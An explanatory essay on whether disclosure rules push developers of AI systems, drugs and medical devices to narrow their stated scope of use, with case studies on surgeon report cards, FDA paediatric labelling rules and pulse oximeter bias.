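# Do disclosure rules make AI developers narrow their stated scope instead of improving safety?

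## What a stated scope is and when narrowing it pays

Laws in several fields require developers to state what their product is for, what it is not for and whom they tested it on. Drug labels and medical devices carry such statements, and a growing number of rules now require them from developers of artificial intelligence. The hope is that a company that must disclose it never tested its software on children will run the test. But the company can instead write "not for use with children" and keep selling to schools. Disclosure rules may push developers toward the disclaimer, but this is a hypothesis. There is also a reasonable argument that not every disclaimer is a way to avoid testing, since a developer that states its product's limits honestly has already done something for safety.

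The hypothesis concerns disclosure mandates, which require a developer to state something without requiring changes to the product. An early example is a 1994 US rule on drug labels, which required manufacturers to state what they knew about use in children without requiring new trials. A testing mandate, by contrast, requires evidence that a product is safe, or works, for a given use or group.

### The terms, with one example

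Suppose a company sells speech-recognition software. Its website offers the software for transcribing business meetings in English. That is the intended use, the legal term for what a maker means its product to do. The company measured the error rate on 2,000 recordings of British and American adults, who are the tested population. It also publishes a model card, a document of a few pages that gives the software's purpose, known weaknesses and test results. Its terms of service include an acceptable-use policy, a set of rules for customers, which forbids transcribing people in secret. The stated scope is all these statements taken together. Here it covers adults speaking English in meetings, and excludes medical dictation and secret recording.

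Researchers proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which suggested a section on intended use listing the main uses, the main users and the out-of-scope uses. Developers were free to define the uses as broadly or as narrowly as they liked. The paper's examples of exclusions are modest and practical. One reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one), and another directs people with colour photographs to a different classifier from the same group. The tested population belongs elsewhere on the card, under evaluation data and quantitative analyses, two of the nine categories listed in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024). Because developers can fill in these parts separately, they can claim a use that the test data didn't cover or exclude one that was never tested.

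Later proposals use exclusions for more purposes. Under the template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), developers list potential misuse as well as uses the model was not designed for, though they are still expected to suggest a better-suited model where there is one. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a separate entry called "Scope", for known issues that the producer has "no intent or ability to resolve". Its example is a card for a language model with no protections, which lists prompt injections (instructions smuggled into a model's input to hijack it) as out of scope. This is candid, which is the reason given for the proposal, but anyone who finds such a fault can also see from the entry that reporting it is pointless.

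Acceptable-use policies carry more legal force. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, make these policies binding by writing them into terms of service or copyright licences. The paper also describes enforcement of such policies across digital technologies as uneven.

Intended use is the hardest of the terms to define, because it may depend on more than what the developer wrote. For medical devices in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), bases it on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Advertising, the device's design or the circumstances of its distribution can show that intent, so a device sold in child sizes might still be intended for children even if its label excludes them. But a firm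 does not acquire a new intended use solely because it knows that health care providers use its device off-label, meaning for a purpose or patient group that the label does not cover. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "intended purpose", which CEE Legal Matters, in *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, quotes as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider".

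### Four answers to an untested group

Now suppose schools start buying the transcription software to score reading-aloud tests. The company doesn't know how well the software works on children's voices. It has four options.

The developer can test the software on children, fix what fails and then list children as users (earned coverage). It can write that the software is not for children while schools go on using it (a paper exclusion). It can build the software to block children, for example by rejecting school accounts (an enforced exclusion). Or it can say nothing about children.

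A paper exclusion, which exists only in the contract, can have the same wording as an enforced one, so telling them apart requires looking at what the product does. A single AI model policy can contain both kinds. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* reports that developers frequently filter training data to remove material relevant to forbidden requests, and that many say they use human ratings of a model's answers to train it away from outputs that would break their policies. A ban backed by such training is at least partly enforced. CEE Legal Matters describes some providers of general-purpose systems adding contract terms against high-risk uses to limit their regulatory risk.

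Some invented figures show how the options compare. Serving children brings the company $10m. Testing and fixing the software costs $4m. The company expects to pay $6m in claims over wrong scores if it leaves the software as it is, and $1m if it fixes it. Assume also that a disclaimer shifts 80% of the $6m to the schools, through courts or contracts, and drives no customers away. The last column shows the same calculation for a smaller group that brings in only $3m.

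| Choice | Payoff in $m | Group worth $10m | Group worth $3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn coverage | revenue − 4 − 1 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Exclude on paper | revenue − 1.2 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Exclude in the product | no revenue, no claims | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Say nothing | revenue − 6 | 4.0 | −3.0 |

With $10m of revenue at stake, testing yields $5m and silence yields $4m, so a company that could not use a disclaimer would test. Even a weak disclaimer can reverse that choice. If it removes a share *s* of the liability, excluding the use on paper yields 10 − 6(1 − *s*), or 4 + 6*s*, in millions of dollars. That exceeds the $5m from testing once *s* passes one sixth, so a modest chance that the disclaimer will hold up in court is enough to make testing the less profitable choice. Revenue does not affect this comparison because the company keeps the customers either way.

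If children bring in $3m in revenue, testing and silence both lose money, so blocking children is better than either. Blocking is the best of all four options if a disclaimer removes less than half of the liability, because the payoff from using the disclaimer, 3 − 6(1 − *s*), is then negative. If the disclaimer removes 80% of the liability, the developer does better to exclude children only on paper and keep serving them, which earns $1.8m. We should therefore expect developers to block a group when it is small and disclaimers are weak.

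If the $6m in expected claims matches the harm the software does, the harm is still $6m after a paper exclusion. The company pays $1.2m of it, and the schools and pupils bear the other $4.8m. Earned coverage would have reduced the harm to $1m.

This result depends on the assumption that nobody heeds the disclaimer. Suppose a share *w* of the schools read it and stop using the product, so the company loses their revenue but also avoids their claims. The paper exclusion then yields 8.8(1 − *w*), and the company does better to test once *w* passes about 43%. The more schools heed the disclaimer, the less reason the company has to use it as protection against claims.

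On these figures the company would write the disclaimer even without a law, which is a problem for the hypothesis. For a mandate to cause narrowing, something must have kept the developer silent beforehand. The economics of disclosure suggests some possible reasons. In the simplest theory silence cannot last, because the best seller discloses to stand out, then the second best does, and buyers assume the worst of whoever is left. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this "unraveling" argument and the many reasons it fails in practice, including that buyers may not notice missing information. A developer whose buyers have not noticed loses sales by raising the subject. A mandate makes its rivals disclose too, and no developer loses much business over a disclaimer that every product carries. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that training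 data disclosures let consumers press developers to improve only if those consumers have a meaningful alternative, and the same point applies here.

A mandate can also lead developers to test on fewer groups of people. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell in which sellers who must publish whatever they learn choose to learn less. A drug company, for example, might limit its studies of side effects. The transcription company would have a similar reason not to test on children's voices, since a bad result would go on the card and "not tested on children" looks better than a high error rate.

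### The case for narrowing

An exclusion can still be honest. No developer can test for everyone, and without a stated limit, developers would often make a vague claim of general usefulness that the evidence does not support. Stating a real limit is better than omitting it, and far better than denying it. A school that reads "not tested on children" can run its own trial, have a teacher supervise the software's use or buy something else. Without that warning, the school will probably assume the software works for children.

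Developers often have good grounds for the limits they state. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) examined the documentation of openly available models and found two main reasons for out-of-scope statements: the model was not designed for the situation, or the stakes were too high for AI. A careful engineer would want users to know about either problem. Narrowing the scope can also improve safety directly if it moves people from a product that serves them badly to one that serves them well.

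All of these benefits depend on who reads the stated limit and what they then do, though, so how much good it does is an empirical question. The pupil whose reading score is wrong never sees the model card, and *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* reports the concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's outputs affect.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

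Health care provides one of the best-studied cases of people changing whom they serve because of a disclosure rule. In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient learns things about their condition that no database includes. Surgeons could therefore improve their published numbers either by operating better or by declining the patients most likely to die.

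Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested which had happened. They used Medicare (the US public insurance programme for older people) claims for 1987 to 1994, and took hospital spending in the year before treatment as a measure of how sick each patient was. They then compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania with the trend in states that had no such report cards (difference-in-differences). As a further safeguard, they followed heart attack patients as well as bypass patients. A surgeon can decline to perform a bypass, which is usually elective, but a heart attack is an emergency, and the patient generally goes to the nearest hospital whether or not that hospital wants the case.

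Patients who received bypasses were healthier after the report cards. Their average prior-year spending in the two states fell from $4,850 in 1990 to $4,511 in 1994, while in the other states it barely changed, from $3,657 to $3,660. With controls added, the illness severity of bypass patients fell by roughly 4 to 5% relative to the rest of the country. There was no such fall among heart attack patients. Surgeons also performed more bypasses, and all of the increase was among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point.

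When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who received a bypass, as earlier studies had done, mortality seemed to fall by about one percentage point. They attribute the fall to a healthier mix of patients, not to better surgery. A developer's test results can improve in the same way if it reports them only for the people still within its stated scope.

They add three cautions. The data cover at most four years of each programme, too short a time for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to retrain. The report cards also did some good, since more of the severely ill heart attack patients were treated at teaching hospitals, which is the sorting that defenders of disclosure hope for. And the problem may be the design more than the idea, because a report card covering everyone with a given illness, instead of everyone who gets a given operation, would leave less room to choose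 patients.

The main criticism is that a change in who gets surgery has two possible causes. Surgeons may turn sick patients away, or patients who have read the report cards may go elsewhere. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?*, separate the two by studying Pennsylvania in the first three years of the 1990s, when hospitals already had a reason to make their results look better but patients had no report cards to read. Any selection then had to come from the providers. Bypass mortality fell by only 0.05 percentage points. Healthier patients and better surgery would each have lowered it, so Chen and Meinecke conclude that neither occurred, at least in the short term. This is a serious objection, but the evidence covers one state, and surgeons may feel less pressure from a table due in a year or two than from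 one already in the newspapers.

Evidence from within New York also weighs against the selection explanation. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) followed the state's hospitals from 1991 to 1999 using detailed clinical records. A hospital that the state flagged for high mortality lost about five bypass patients a month over the next year, or roughly 10% of the average hospital's volume. The losses were among healthier patients, and the number of severe cases did not change. Risk-adjusted mortality at flagged hospitals then fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before the flag. Some of that fall may be chance, since a more typical year tends to follow an unusually bad one. But the results are hard to reconcile with a simple account in which bad hospitals protect their scores by turning away the sick. However, because the study compares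 hospitals within one state, it would miss a shift away from risky patients that happened at all of them.

The dispute is unresolved. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), finds both modest improvements in some outcomes and avoidance of high-risk cases. On balance, given the national study, the report cards probably shifted surgery toward healthier patients, but it is less certain how much of that shift surgeons caused.

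The analogy with AI is also limited because a surgeon who declines a patient does not operate or collect the fee, so Dranove and colleagues measured something closer to enforced exclusion. The transcription company can exclude children from its stated scope and still bill the school. If surgeons gave up income to protect a published number, a developer that gives up no income has more reason to narrow its scope, but we cannot tell from the surgical evidence whether developers do.

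### What would show that a mandate caused narrowing

If a company adds "not for children" to its model card the month after a law takes effect, the timing alone doesn't show that the law narrowed the product's scope. The software may always have been for adults, and the company may have written this down only because of the law. Researchers first need to establish the scope before the mandate, using old advertisements, contracts and sales pitches as well as old documentation. If the company used to market the software to schools, the new exclusion narrowed the scope, but if it never sold to schools, the exclusion only documents an existing limit.

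Lawsuits, press scandals and changes in the technology can make every developer more cautious at once, so a comparison over time must also include similar products that the mandate did not reach, either in another jurisdiction or below a size threshold. If the share of products excluding children rises from 20% to 60% where the rule applies and from 20% to 45% where it does not, the rule accounts for 15 of the 40 points. This estimate holds only if the share would have risen equally in both groups without the rule. That assumption would fail if a legislature acted because developers in its territory were already moving to exclude children. Dranove and colleagues had to make the corresponding assumption about New York and Pennsylvania.

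The last thing to check is whether children kept using the software. If schools stopped using it after reading the disclaimer, the warning worked. If the software now blocks children, the exclusion is enforced. It is a paper exclusion only if use continued roughly as before with no new testing to support it. Evidence of use is the hardest to get because developers hold the usage records. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) calls for disclosure of real use cases, arguing that nobody can evaluate a system by its actual usage without them. It also notes that US federal agencies have had trouble compiling even the inventories of their own AI uses that an executive order requires.

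Where usage data exist, the heart attack example suggests measuring what happened to all the children who might have used the software, including those the new wording excludes, because the error rate for approved users can fall even if every child is served as badly as before.

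## Drug labels and children in the United States

Drug labeling in the United States is one of the few cases in which a regulator counted how companies responded to a disclosure mandate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each prescription drug together with its label, which states the diseases the drug treats, the patients it suits and the dose. Doctors may also prescribe a drug off-label, meaning for uses or patients its label doesn't cover, and they have long treated children with drugs that manufacturers tested only on adults. A manufacturer can therefore leave children out of a drug's stated scope and still earn money from prescriptions for them.

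### The 1979 and 1994 rules

In 1979 FDA created a "Pediatric use" subsection in drug labels, hoping that manufacturers would regularly fill it with useful information, but they mostly did not. In 1990 the American Academy of Pediatrics informally surveyed the new drugs approved between 1984 and 1989 and found no information on use in children for 80% of them, according to FDA's *Specific Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drugs* (1994). The figure somewhat overstates the gap, because some drugs have no use in children. FDA's *Regulations Requiring Manufacturers To Assess the Safety and Effectiveness of New Drugs* (1997), the proposal for a later rule, suggests that as many as 42% of the drugs with a possible use in children might have had such information.

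FDA suspected that manufacturers had misunderstood the 1979 rule. The rule required controlled trials in children to support any recommendation for children, and although FDA could waive this requirement, few companies used the waiver. One commenter on the 1994 rule offered the simpler explanation that no law obliged companies to run the trials and they stood to lose money by running them.

The 1994 rule followed FDA's diagnosis. A company selling an asthma drug it had tested on adults, for example, first had to review the existing data and decide whether the disease and the drug's good and bad effects were similar enough in adults and children for the adult trials to count as evidence for both. If they were, the company would usually add any further safety data and measurements of how children's bodies absorb and clear the drug (pharmacokinetics), which are needed to set a dose. It then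 had until 13 December 1996 to file a supplement, an application to change the label.

If the evidence was insufficient, the label had to include the statement "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." If it was insufficient only for some ages, the company had to name those ages in the statement. The company also had to list any specific hazard to children, and it could propose other wording if none of the standard statements fit. The rule did not require new trials, though FDA maintained that it already had the power to require them in particular cases.

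This made it less expensive to get a label that covered children, since many drugs no longer needed a full set of trials in children. But using the sentence cost even less, and one commenter warned that the sentence might discourage companies from developing better information. The commenter wanted FDA to phase in mandatory safety testing. FDA replied that this was beyond the scope of the rule.

Another comment warned that if a company recommended a drug for children based on adult trials and a child was harmed, those trials might be a poor defence in court. FDA answered that clinical data should settle the matter, "not a vague concern about liability", but a company's lawyers would presumably take the concern seriously. For them, the sentence on the label was attractive not only because it was cheap but also because it made no claim about children that the company would have to defend.

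### How manufacturers responded

Four years later, FDA reported the results in *Regulations Requiring Manufacturers to Assess the Safety and Effectiveness of New Drugs* (1998). Companies had submitted supplements for about 430 drugs and biologics (medicines derived from living material, such as vaccines), out of the thousands on the market. Over half of the supplements only asked to add the sentence. Others made small wording changes or included possibly relevant data without analysing it. In all, about 75% of the supplements brought no significant improvement. About 65 contained adequate information for all the relevant ages, and about 35 more did so for some of them.

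Those hundred or so products support the case for disclosure. Their manufacturers already had access to the evidence, and the rule got it onto the label without enrolling another child in a trial. For most of the other products, the evidence did not exist, and the rule gave nobody a reason to produce it.

The count is good evidence that disclosure alone produced little testing, but weak evidence that it made companies narrow their scope by dropping uses they had previously claimed. Few of these labels had ever recommended the drug for children, so the new sentence usually described an existing gap. The wording was not new either, as one commenter in 1994 estimated that about 80% of labels already excluded children or limited use to certain ages. FDA also had no comparison group of drugs outside the rule, and drug companies complained that the agency was judging the rule before it had acted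 on all the supplements.

Children went on taking the drugs. Using 1994 prescription data, FDA listed the ten drugs that doctors most often prescribed to children outside hospital even though the labels had a disclaimer or inadequate information for their age group. Together the ten accounted for over 5 million prescriptions in a year. Doctors prescribed an albuterol solution for asthma about 1.6 million times to children under 12, and the antidepressant Prozac 349,000 times to children under 16, including 3,000 times to infants under one. These are estimates scaled up from a sample of doctors, and the makers of two of the drugs disputed them. FDA noted that by 1998 only one of the ten had gained adequate labelling for the relevant age group.

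So where a label had a disclaimer at all, it was a paper exclusion, although doctors rather than manufacturers chose to disregard it. Doctors often had little choice. Unlike a school, which can switch to other software, a doctor with a sick child might have only an untested drug and an older one that worked less well. Some insurers did follow the labels, and this hurt patients. One commenter complained in 1994 that they often refused to pay for cancer drugs for children because the label did not list that use.

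The sentence also gave no dosing guidance to doctors who prescribed the drug to children anyway, and scaling down an adult dose by weight can be dangerous. Fentanyl, an opioid used in anaesthesia, reaches two to three times the adult concentration in a newborn's blood at a comparable dose per kilogram. In the 1950s doctors gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol before anyone had properly studied it in them. Their immature livers could not clear it, and the first two reports described 23 deaths.

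The 1994 rule dealt mainly with drugs already on sale. FDA counted how many new drugs with a possible use in children had at least some information about children on the label at approval. The table combines FDA's yearly figures. The last two columns track the companies that promised to do studies after approval or that FDA asked to do them.

| Year of approval | New drugs of possible use in children | With some information on children at approval | Share | Studies promised or requested for later | Information later added |
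|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 16 | 9 | 56% | 7 | 1 |
| 1992 | 14 | 4 | 29% | 10 | 0 |
| 1993 | 14 | 5 | 36% | 10 | 2 |
| 1994 | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 1995 | 14 | 5 | 36% | 10 | 2 |
| 1996 | 40 | 15 | 38% | 17 | 2 |
| 1997 | 27 | 9 | 33% | 6 | not given |

The share fell in 1992, before the 1994 rule existed, and then stayed between roughly 30 and 40%, so the rule neither raised it nor visibly lowered it. FDA's text compared only 1991, 1996 and 1997, when the figures were 9 of 16 drugs, 15 of 40 and 9 of 27. That comparison suggests a steep fall, but 1991 looks like an exception when the years in between are included. (The 1998 text prints the 1991 figure as 9 of 17, but its own yearly figures and the 1997 proposal both give 16.)

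Drug companies pointed to the studies they had planned for drugs approved in 1996. FDA responded that companies had promised, or it had requested, 27 studies for drugs approved from 1991 to 1993, and that five to seven years later these had led to three additions to labels.

### Paying for tests and requiring them

Congress first tried a financial incentive. Under a 1997 law, a company that carried out the studies in children that FDA requested got six more months of any patent or other exclusivity its drug already had. The extension delayed generic competitors, so the company could keep its price high. The company had to do the studies properly, but it got the extension whatever they found. Originally, even an inconclusive study qualified, and the company did not have to add the findings to the label.

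The value of a six-month delay in generic competition depends on the drug's sales. In its 1998 analysis, FDA assumed that for each age group a pharmacokinetic study costs $100,000 and an effectiveness study $150,000. It put the cost of a new form of the drug that small children can take, such as a syrup, at about $1 million. Testing two age groups and developing the new form would therefore cost about $1.5 million. A rough estimate of the benefit can assume that generic competition would take away 60% of the company's sales. For a drug that sells $500 million a year, the delay is then worth $150 million in revenue, about a hundred times the total cost. For a drug that sells $2 million a year, it is worth $600,000, and the company would lose money by testing. On these assumptions, the company gains only if annual sales exceed about $5 million.

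The FDA expected much the same pattern, with companies studying their best sellers, whether or not children needed those drugs most, and avoiding newborns and infants, who are the hardest and most expensive to study. The law offered nothing for drugs without patent protection, for most antibiotics or for biologics.

Companies did respond to the incentive, though. Scrip's *Pediatric labeling milestone*, a trade press report, counts more than 250 studies in children covering 125 products after the 1997 law, compared with 11 studies in the seven years before it. The incentive cannot account for all of these, because FDA was also requiring studies during part of that period.

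In December 1998, FDA issued a rule requiring companies to assess a drug's safety and effectiveness in children when they sought approval for a new active ingredient, disease, dosage form, dosing regimen or route of administration. FDA would waive the requirement if the drug offered children no meaningful advantage over existing treatments and few children were likely to use it. It set the threshold for use at 50,000 children with the disease. It would also waive the requirement if studies were impracticable or the drug was probably unsafe or ineffective in children, and it could defer studies until after the drug's approval for adults. To require studies of a drug already on the market, FDA had to show that the lack of information could put children at significant risk, and either that many children took the drug or that it would help them more than existing treatments.

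Companies could no longer avoid testing drugs in children by limiting the label to adults, but they could still limit which diseases the label covered. A company that sought approval to treat high blood pressure in adults might have to test the drug in children with high blood pressure. It did not have to test the drug for any disease the label did not cover, even one that doctors widely used the drug to treat in children.

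### The 2002 judgment

The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert challenged the 1998 rule in court. FDA told the court more than once that the manufacturers themselves were not complaining. The plaintiffs argued that FDA could not make a company study uses "for which they do not intend to seek approval", or develop a form of the drug for those uses. On this view, a company that sought approval only for adults limited what FDA could require it to prove.

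The statute required a drug to be safe and effective under the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its label. FDA argued that when a disease affects both adults and children, a label for that disease suggests use in children, even if it expressly disclaims that use, because doctors will predictably prescribe the drug to them. The plaintiffs pointed out that many of these disclaimers came from FDA's 1994 rule. FDA had ordered companies to write that safety in children was not established, and was now treating the same labels as suggesting that children take the drug.

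District judge Henry Kennedy (2002) sided with the plaintiffs in *FDA Does Not Have The Authority to Require Pediatric Testing of Drugs*. He wrote that a use the label nowhere indicates and specifically disclaims is "quite simply, not 'suggested' by that label". He thought FDA had confused what a label suggests with what is likely or foreseeable. If foreseeable use were enough, he reasoned, FDA could regulate every common off-label use, and he believed Congress had never meant to give it that power. He also quoted a 1992 speech in which David Kessler, then head of FDA, told paediatricians that if an application covered only adults, "we're stuck".

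A stronger FDA argument was that a label is misleading if it omits important facts about a drug's customary use. Kennedy called this a close question but decided that power over labels did not by itself let FDA order new studies and formulations. He also observed that a drug not yet on sale has no customary use.

Kennedy's other main ground was that Congress had already chosen a different method. Earlier in 2002 it had passed the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act, which renewed the exclusivity incentive, let FDA request studies, and set up public funding for some that companies declined to do. In his view, FDA could not add a mandatory system to this voluntary one. He ruled only that FDA lacked the authority to make the 1998 rule, and expressly left open whether it was the better policy.

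The judgment matters to the wider question about disclosure because a sentence meant to inform doctors became an argument against making companies test. FDA might well have lost without that argument, given what Kennedy said about Congress, but the case shows how a disclosure mandate can get in the way of a later testing mandate. If the scope a company writes for itself also determines what a regulator may ask it to prove, each exclusion benefits the company beyond any protection it gives in lawsuits.

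### Testing duties from Congress

In 2003 Congress passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA), which gave FDA the power that Kennedy had found it lacked. PREA lets FDA require studies in children for much the same range of applications as the 1998 rule. In FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), Dionna Green, director of FDA's Office of Pediatric Therapeutics, described how PREA now works alongside the incentive. Under both PREA and the incentive law, the label must describe the completed studies, whether the results are positive, negative or inconclusive. This closes a gap in the 1997 scheme, which let a company receive six months of extra exclusivity without changing the label.

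Under PREA, as before, a company had to study a drug in children only for the disease it claimed the drug treated in adults. Companies rarely had to study cancer drugs in children, because children seldom get the cancers common in adults and FDA often waived the studies. Yet a childhood cancer may depend on the same faulty molecule as an adult tumour in a different organ, so a drug that attacks the molecule might help in both. A company could avoid testing whether its drug helped children by naming the adult disease in its application.

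The RACE for Children Act of 2017 changed when companies must study cancer drugs in children. Since August 2020, the company behind a new drug for an adult cancer has had to investigate it in children if the drug's molecular target is substantially relevant to the growth or progression of a childhood cancer, whatever disease the label names. Green reported 73 planned studies under the Act in its first five years, and said that FDA could have required only 14 such studies under the earlier law. Some of the planned studies will presumably fail or run late. Both figures cover the same period, so general growth in cancer research does not explain the difference.

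Drugs for other rare diseases remain outside PREA. FDA gives these drugs "orphan" designation, which 52% of the new drugs approved in 2024 had, according to FDA figures that the American Academy of Pediatrics cited at the meeting. The Academy's speaker, the paediatrician and law professor Anjali Deshmukh, said that companies voluntarily study many orphan drugs in children, but that as many as 36% of those for rare diseases affecting children reach the market without complete paediatric information. Pink Sheet's *Full Pediatric Labeling Is Lacking For One Third Of Orphan Drugs* reports a similar share from FDA's review, with some improvement over the preceding three years. Companies may seek orphan designation for its other benefits rather than to avoid tests, but it has the same effect on the testing duty whatever their reason.

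### More information, often late

Drug labels contain far more information about children than they did before 1997, when, according to FDA, more than 80% of approved drugs had none specific to children. FDA has since announced that over 1,000 drugs and biologics have gained such information. At the 2025 meeting, Deshmukh reported more than 1,335 label changes under the two laws. In 2024, the latest full year for which FDA has given a figure, 51 drugs and 25 biologics gained information on use in children.

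A label change does not always mean that a drug has become available to children. FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* includes new safety information that advises against use in some children. In FDA's *Annual Pediatric Labeling Changes Summary Through 2021*, the changes made under the incentive law from 2007 to 2021 total 77, and 39 of them include a statement that safety and effectiveness in children are not established.

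This is nearly the wording used in 1994, when it usually meant that nobody had studied the drug in children. In these cases it followed a study, so a doctor can learn something from it, particularly when the label also describes what the study found. Anyone who measures narrowing by counting disclaimers would treat the two kinds of label alike and miss most of what changed in between.

Companies often complete the required studies late or not at all. In *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025) followed every new drug that FDA approved from 2011 to 2023 for which PREA required studies in children after approval. Excluding drugs that companies later withdrew, this covered 166 drugs and 338 required studies, of which 222 were due by the end of 2024. Companies had completed 55% of those 222 studies, and only 24.3% by the original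 deadline. FDA had agreed to extend the deadlines for more than half, by an average of 2.9 years.

Of the 117 drugs with studies due, 64 (54.7%) had new information for doctors on the label. Of these, 45 were approved for children for the first time, 12 were approved for a wider age range, and 7 had labels with a finding that the drug had not proved safe or effective in children. The unfavourable findings took an average of 8.3 years to appear, compared with 5.7 years for first approvals. With only seven such drugs, this difference is weak evidence that companies held back bad news, and trials that are going badly may take longer to finish.

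Companies faced little penalty for missing a deadline. When McGonigle and colleagues published in December 2025, PREA barred FDA from fining companies for late pediatric studies, although FDA could fine them for late studies in adults. FDA could send a letter of non-compliance and publish it, but only after the final deadline had passed. Deshmukh's team examined the letters from 2015 to 2023 and found that nearly half of the studies involved were still delayed and that nine companies had never replied. FDA's public PREA table had 195 entries by May 2026, according to Pharma Now's *FDA's 195-entry PREA table signals tighter pediatric enforcement* (2026).

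A deferred study therefore has some of the effects of a disclaimer. The adult drug goes on sale, doctors prescribe it to children, and information on the right dose comes years later, if at all. Unlike a disclaimer, though, a deferral leaves someone legally required to find out the right dose, which eventually happened in just over half of cases.

### Incentive, compulsion and the objection to testing children

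FDA thinks requiring studies has done more than the incentive. Most of the label changes came from required studies, and Green told the 2025 meeting that the authority to require them drives drug development for children "to a much greater extent than the incentive program". The count of label changes favours PREA somewhat, because PREA applies automatically to a wide range of applications, whereas the incentive starts with a request from FDA and is of no use to a drug without exclusivity left to extend. The count also does not measure how valuable each study was.

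The incentive covers studies that PREA does not require. FDA can use it to request studies of orphan drugs, and of diseases in children that the company never sought approval to treat in adults. A company can otherwise create these gaps in PREA's coverage by choosing what to put on the label. In return, patients and insurers pay brand prices for another six months, which for a best-selling drug can cost them many times what the studies did.

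Neither method does much for old drugs that have lost their patents, since no company has exclusivity to gain from them or a new application to file. The US National Institutes of Health pays researchers to run the trials for these drugs. An official from the institute in charge told the 2025 meeting that the programme had produced 26 label updates, with 11 more in preparation, but that the institute had to cut its contract spending from $18 million to $11 million that year. Deshmukh added that the programme had never been able to afford the large trials that establish whether a drug works in children.

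The cost of requiring companies to study drugs in children looks modest beside the industry's revenues. FDA estimated in 1998 that its rule would require about 378 extra studies a year on 82 drugs, with 10,860 children taking part. It put the cost at almost $80 million a year, or about $47 million after subtracting studies that companies would do anyway to gain exclusivity. FDA had revised these figures after companies complained that its estimates for the 1997 proposal were far too low. One commenter had predicted that 34,000 children a year would take part, and a trade association had said that a single new formulation could cost up to $3.5 million. FDA could not quantify the benefits. It calculated that if better information closed a quarter of the gap in hospital admissions between children and middle-aged adults for five serious illnesses, this would save $228 million a year, but it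 had no evidence that the gap would close by that much.

The ethical objection is stronger than the financial one. Young children cannot consent to a trial, some will receive a placebo, and the child who bears the risk may gain nothing from the result. A drug company commenting on the 1998 rule said that parents often refuse to enrol their children and that there may be too few patients near any suitable hospital. FDA answered that an ethics board must approve every study, that most trials in children can wait until adult trials have shown some evidence of safety or benefit, and that adult data can often replace a full trial of effectiveness.

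Adult trials can be a poor guide to whether a drug is safe and effective in children. A commenter on the 1994 rule gave the example of tricyclic antidepressants, saying that controlled studies had cast doubt on whether they worked in children and that reports suggested a risk of sudden cardiac death that adult data might not have revealed.

The strongest answer to the objection is that children take the drugs anyway. Without a trial they face the same risks, but with no ethics board, no planned dose and no record of the outcome to help later children. Giving newborns chloramphenicol was in effect an experiment. This argument fails for a drug that few children would ever take, which is why the waivers matter. It also depends on someone finishing the trial. McGonigle and colleagues warn that several companies may be competing for the same small group of patients, so that none of their trials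 recruits enough, and they want FDA to focus its requirements on the drugs that children most need. Recruitment is even harder once a drug is on sale for adults, because a family can get it from their own doctor and has little reason to join a trial where the child might receive a placebo.

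## Device labels, skin colour and untested patient groups

Medical device makers, like drug companies, often sell to people they never tested the product on, and US law does less to make device makers run the tests. The Pediatric Research Equity Act covers drugs and biologics but not devices. Most devices that FDA reviews reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's guidance documents describe the evidence it would like to see, but they are not binding.

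The best-documented case of an untested patient group involves people with dark skin and the pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on a fingertip that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen, so an error can leave a sick patient without it.

### Why skin pigment affects the reading

Oxygen saturation is the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. To measure it directly, someone has to draw blood from an artery and run it through an analyser. An oximeter avoids this by passing red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than haemoglobin that doesn't. Each heartbeat pushes arterial blood into the finger, so the part of the signal that pulses comes from that blood, while the steady part comes mostly from skin, bone and other tissue. The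 device combines the two into a ratio:

R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

The device converts R into a saturation using a curve the maker fitted to blood tests from healthy volunteers breathing low-oxygen air. A common textbook approximation of the curve is 110 − 25R. If the true R is 0.88, the saturation is 88%, but a device that measures 0.76 will display 91%.

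NEJM Journal Watch notes that the amount of melanin can affect the reading, although in theory pigment should cancel out in the division because it absorbs the same share of light throughout the heartbeat. Melanin absorbs more red light than infrared, which weakens the red signal and lets noise distort it. The red lamp also emits a narrow band of wavelengths instead of a single one, and melanin filters that band unevenly. If most of the volunteers used to derive the curve had light skin, it will be slightly wrong for everyone else. FDA's outside advisers said in 2022 that other factors, including poor blood flow at the sensor, also account for some of the difference between patients.

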